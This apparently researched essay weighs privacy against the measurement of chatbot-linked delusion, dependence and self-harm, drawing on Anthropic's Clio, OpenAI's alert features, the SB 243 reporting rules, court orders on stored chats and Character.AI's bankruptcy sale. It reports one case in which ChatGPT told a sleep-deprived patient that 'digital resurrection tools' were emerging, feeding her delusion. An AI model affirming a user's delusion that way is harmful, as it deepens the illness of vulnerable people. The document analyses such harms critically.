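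The appendix accompanied a pilot in which researchers from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation group METR ran their own studies through the tool. Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the summaries it was about to publish. They could not identify anyone, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group sizes substantially.

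In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio and extracted the medical history from up to 65% of invented patients' chats. They argue that the Imperial audit doesn't rule out such an attack, because the audit assumed a weaker attacker. Anthropic considers this kind of attack possible but far too difficult to be worth the reward. The audit's more reassuring result is compatible with theirs, since the audit tested one set of published summaries and they tested Clio's design. The published summaries are probably safe, but it would be wrong to promise users that nothing could leak.

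The privacy layers also limit what researchers can count. Suppose they sample 250,000 conversations, about as many as each group in the pilot, and actual reality distortion occurs in 0.048% of them, the rate Sharma and colleagues found. The sample would contain 120 such conversations. If these were spread evenly across ten themes and the minimum group size was 50, the software would drop all ten groups or merge them into broader ones. Sharma and colleagues avoided this by having a model classify every conversation before they used the groups for examples.

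Anthropic warns against using the groups to measure how common a harm is. The instructions for writing summaries favour naming harmful behaviour, so the tool flags many harmless conversations. If a question requires the model to find a problem in every conversation, it will report one even when there is none.

Dependence is even harder to detect, because privacy restrictions limited Sharma and colleagues to single transcripts. Anthropic argues that nobody can identify users by combining studies, because each draws a new random sample, but says it would have to reconsider this if it allowed research that follows people over time. Researchers would need to follow the same users to detect dependence, so better detection would weaken this protection.

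Anthropic also uses Clio to look for people who break its rules. These safety runs skip the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. How well Clio protects privacy therefore depends on its settings and on who has access, as well as on the software.

### Flagging one person for help or referral

Counting harmful conversations does not help the people who had them. To help one of them, a company must identify the account, and usually somebody must read the conversation.

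OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes how the company handled threats to other people as of August 2025. When its systems detected a user who seemed to be planning violence, a small team reviewed the conversation and could ban the account. If the reviewers saw an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, OpenAI might tell the police. It did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

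According to OpenAI, an adult with a personal ChatGPT account can now name one trusted contact who may be alerted if they appear at risk of self-harm. When ChatGPT detects a serious risk, it first encourages the user to contact that person. Thurrott's *ChatGPT Expands Safety Options With New Trusted Contact Feature for Adults* reports that human reviewers then decide whether to send an alert, and that OpenAI aims to finish this review in under an hour. The alert mentions that self-harm came up in a worrying way and suggests checking in, but it includes no part of the chat.

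This feature seems a reasonable compromise between telling nobody and calling the police. The user chooses who finds out and can choose nobody. But it is least useful to the people this kind of detection is meant to reach. A woman who has dropped all her friends for a companion chatbot may have nobody to name, and a man who believes his wife is spying on him will not name her.

False flags also do more damage here than in a count, where they only distort a percentage. In the earlier invented example of a classifier for psychosis or mania, 630 flags per million users were right and 999 were wrong. If reviewers read all 1,629 conversations and correctly dismissed nine in ten of the false flags, about 100 unaffected people would still be treated as ill. The other 899 would avoid this only because a stranger had read their chats. Less review would better protect their privacy but let more false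 alarms through.

The safety summaries that ChatGPT carries from one conversation to the next can also contain mistakes. OpenAI consulted mental health specialists on when to create the summaries and how long to take them into account. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. An inaccurate summary could make ChatGPT respond more cautiously to a user in a later, unrelated conversation.

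OpenAI could in principle use similar notes to detect dependence. But to notice a woman gradually withdrawing from her friends, the company would have to keep notes about her attachments for months, and many users would find that intrusion worse than the problem itself.

### Asking people to donate their chats

Researchers can avoid reading conversations secretly by asking users for their logs, as in the 19-user study. Users who donate logs know that someone will read them, and they can leave out conversations they want to keep private. Researchers can also ask them about events outside the chat.

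The study planned by the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and Stanford would also link patients' chats to their mental health histories and treatment records. Those records could help explain cases like one that López González describes. The patient had slept little for days and had become convinced that her dead brother, a software engineer, had left behind a digital version of himself. ChatGPT told her that a full download of his consciousness was impossible, but also that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging in real life. She was taking prescribed stimulants and was prone to magical thinking, so no one could tell from the chat alone why she became ill.

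Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist on the project, considers whether chatbots catalyze or amplify psychosis, and also whether heavy chatbot use is a symptom of it. He compares this last possibility to a patient who takes many showers when becoming manic, though the showers do not cause the mania.

Consent is difficult in such a study. Someone in the middle of a delusion may agree because the chatbot has told them their discovery must reach scientists, or refuse because they think the doctors are part of a plot. Waiting until people recover to ask them is safer, but excludes those who don't recover. Chats also contain other people's secrets, such as a husband's drinking or a sister's abortion, and those people haven't consented.

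The results could also affect people who never took part. Sarma hopes to find markers in the logs that predict a crisis, which companies could use to restrict access to a chatbot or alert a child's parents. Donors who agree to research are therefore helping to build a detector that could be used on other people's conversations. That may well be worthwhile, but researchers should disclose it in the consent form.

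Donated logs are also a poor basis for estimating how common harm is. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 users have a chatbot-associated delusion. If 20% of the unaffected users donate their logs but only 5% of the affected users do, the researchers receive 19,800 logs from unaffected users and 50 from affected ones. Even if they classified every log correctly, they would find delusions in 0.25% of the logs, a quarter of the true 1%.

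### Publishing counts by law

A government can require companies to publish figures without giving anyone new access to chats. California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) does this for companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help.

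From 1 July 2027, operators must report to California's Office of Suicide Prevention every year. They must state how many times in the previous calendar year they showed a user a crisis service referral. They must also describe their procedures for detecting and responding to users' suicidal thoughts, and for keeping the chatbot from talking about suicide. The reports must not contain personal information about users, and the office will publish data from them.

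The law reveals little private information, but the count it requires will be hard to interpret. An operator would report 10,000 notices whether 10,000 people each saw one or 500 people each wrote about suicide 20 times. The reports may contain only the items that the law lists, and these don't include the number of users, so nobody could calculate a rate from the reports alone.

A low total could mean that a chatbot has few users, that few of them are suicidal, or that the operator's software misses most of those who are. An operator that improves its detection will look worse because its total will rise. The law requires evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts, but Daily Journal notes that it doesn't say which methods are suitable. Operators also don't have to report the results of that measurement.

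The number of notices will not reflect delusion or dependence unless the person also writes about suicide or self-harm. Allan Brooks's delusion might not have been counted, and nor would the dependence of a woman who seemed content to spend every evening with her companion chatbot. This is not a flaw in a law about suicide prevention, but a fall in notices would not show that companion chatbots had become safer in general.

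To include the other harms, legislators would have to require companies to report at least the number of users flagged for each harm, the number of active users and the classifiers' tested error rates. They would also have to define dependence clearly enough for two companies to count it the same way. Someone would have to read chats to test the classifiers, so such a law would intrude on users' privacy more than SB 243 does.

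### When stored chats escape their first purpose

Each of these designs uses chats that a company has stored for its own reasons. Users have to trust the company's current plans for those chats and anything a court, a creditor or a new owner may do with them later.

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023. In May 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, because they might contain evidence. OpenAI normally erased chats within 30 days after users deleted them, but the order required it to keep them, except those of certain business and educational customers. The duty to keep new chats ended in September 2025, but OpenAI retained the chats it had already set aside.

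In November 2025, the magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers suing it 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. The publishers wanted to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. OpenAI objected that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case, but the district judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. He noted that users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily, unlike people whose phones the police had tapped.

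The publishers had a legitimate reason to ask, and court rules restricted who could see the logs. But the users had not written their messages for use in a copyright dispute. If one conversation in 2,000 dealt with suicidal thoughts, the sample would contain 10,000 such conversations. Removing names protects privacy less in a long conversation than in a short one, because the combination of a person's job, illness and family troubles may identify them.

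Character.AI's chats came up for sale after the company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. The sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million belonging to minors, according to *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026). It also included users' profiles and internet addresses. Some of the chats were conversations with "therapist" characters about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. The company had stated in its privacy policy that it did not sell personal information for money, but the US Trustee's office, which oversees bankruptcies, considered the policy ambiguous.

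The sale also included the risk scores that Character.AI had assigned to users it had flagged. A company that scores its users to protect them creates a list of vulnerable people, which a buyer could use for other purposes. Deleting the scores once they are no longer needed would protect users better than promising to limit who may read them.

Forty-two attorneys general objected to the sale, arguing that nothing in the deal limited what the buyer could do with the data or required it to honour deletion requests. According to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Keeping Kids Safe* (2026), the court had already ordered, at the states' urging, that an independent privacy ombudsman be appointed to advise it.

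In early December, the company Smirks and Pangs won the auction for Character.ai with a bid of more than $32 million. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) explains that adults' accounts and chat histories will move to the new owner so that adults can keep using the service, but the accounts and associated data of users under 18 will not be transferred. The court still has to approve the sale, and a hearing is set for 7 and 8 December.

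Character.AI denies that this is a sale to a data buyer, and users would indeed lose their chat histories if these did not move with the platform. Excluding minors is also a real concession. However, the announcement does not specify what happens to chats that someone wrote at 16 if they have since turned 18. It describes the buyer as committed to high privacy standards, but a commitment in a press release protects users much less than a term in the contract.

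### Should outside researchers see more?

Researchers outside the companies have good reason to want more than summaries. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* acknowledges that companies' analyses often answer the companies' own questions. In its pilot, outsiders could choose the questions, but nobody could read the underlying conversations, so it was hard to catch mistakes in how the model sorted them. Independent clinicians with access to the text could measure how many flags were right, and researchers able to follow accounts over time could look for dependence.

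Medicine offers a precedent in the Aarhus team's search of psychiatric patients' notes, since Danish law allows approved projects to use health records without asking each patient. Supporters of access can also argue that the companies already hold the chats and process them with software. Letting a few supervised clinicians read them would add little to that exposure and might reveal a harm that affects hundreds of thousands of people.

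This argument depends on careful readers being able to tell from the text who is unwell, which Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues doubt. If they can't, giving outsiders access would produce a second set of unreliable labels. The argument also requires either that an ethics board's approval can replace each user's consent, or that people who consent are similar enough to those who refuse for the results to apply to both.

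Opponents can reply that a psychiatric patient knows the doctor is taking notes, whereas someone who confides in a companion chatbot has often been told that nobody else will see the conversation. Researchers most want to read the chats of the people who most need that privacy. In the earlier invented example, clinicians would have to read the chats of about 14,000 people to find one case the classifier had missed. Sending copies of chats outside the company also creates more opportunities for someone to steal, subpoena or sell them.

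The case against access depends on assumptions too. One is that the chilling effect would outweigh what researchers would learn, which nobody has shown. Another is that less intrusive methods have tolerable error rates, but donated logs could miss three quarters of the harm, as in the example above, and hospital notes miss nearly everyone who never sees a psychiatrist. A third is that most users would refuse if asked, which companies could check by asking them.

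The opponents are right to object to handing over millions of chats, since the two legal disputes show how little control users have once somebody else wants their data. But measuring a classifier's precision takes only hundreds of conversations, and clinicians could read those on the company's own systems without taking copies. Asking users for consent at sign-up would let them decide while they were well. They would get a yearly reminder and could withdraw at any time.

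Users who agreed to let researchers read their chats would differ from those who refused. The company could check how much by publishing the share of users its classifier flags in each group, without anyone reading the refusers' chats. If the classifier flagged 0.05% of those who agreed and 0.15% of those who refused, researchers would know that their volunteers poorly represented the other users.
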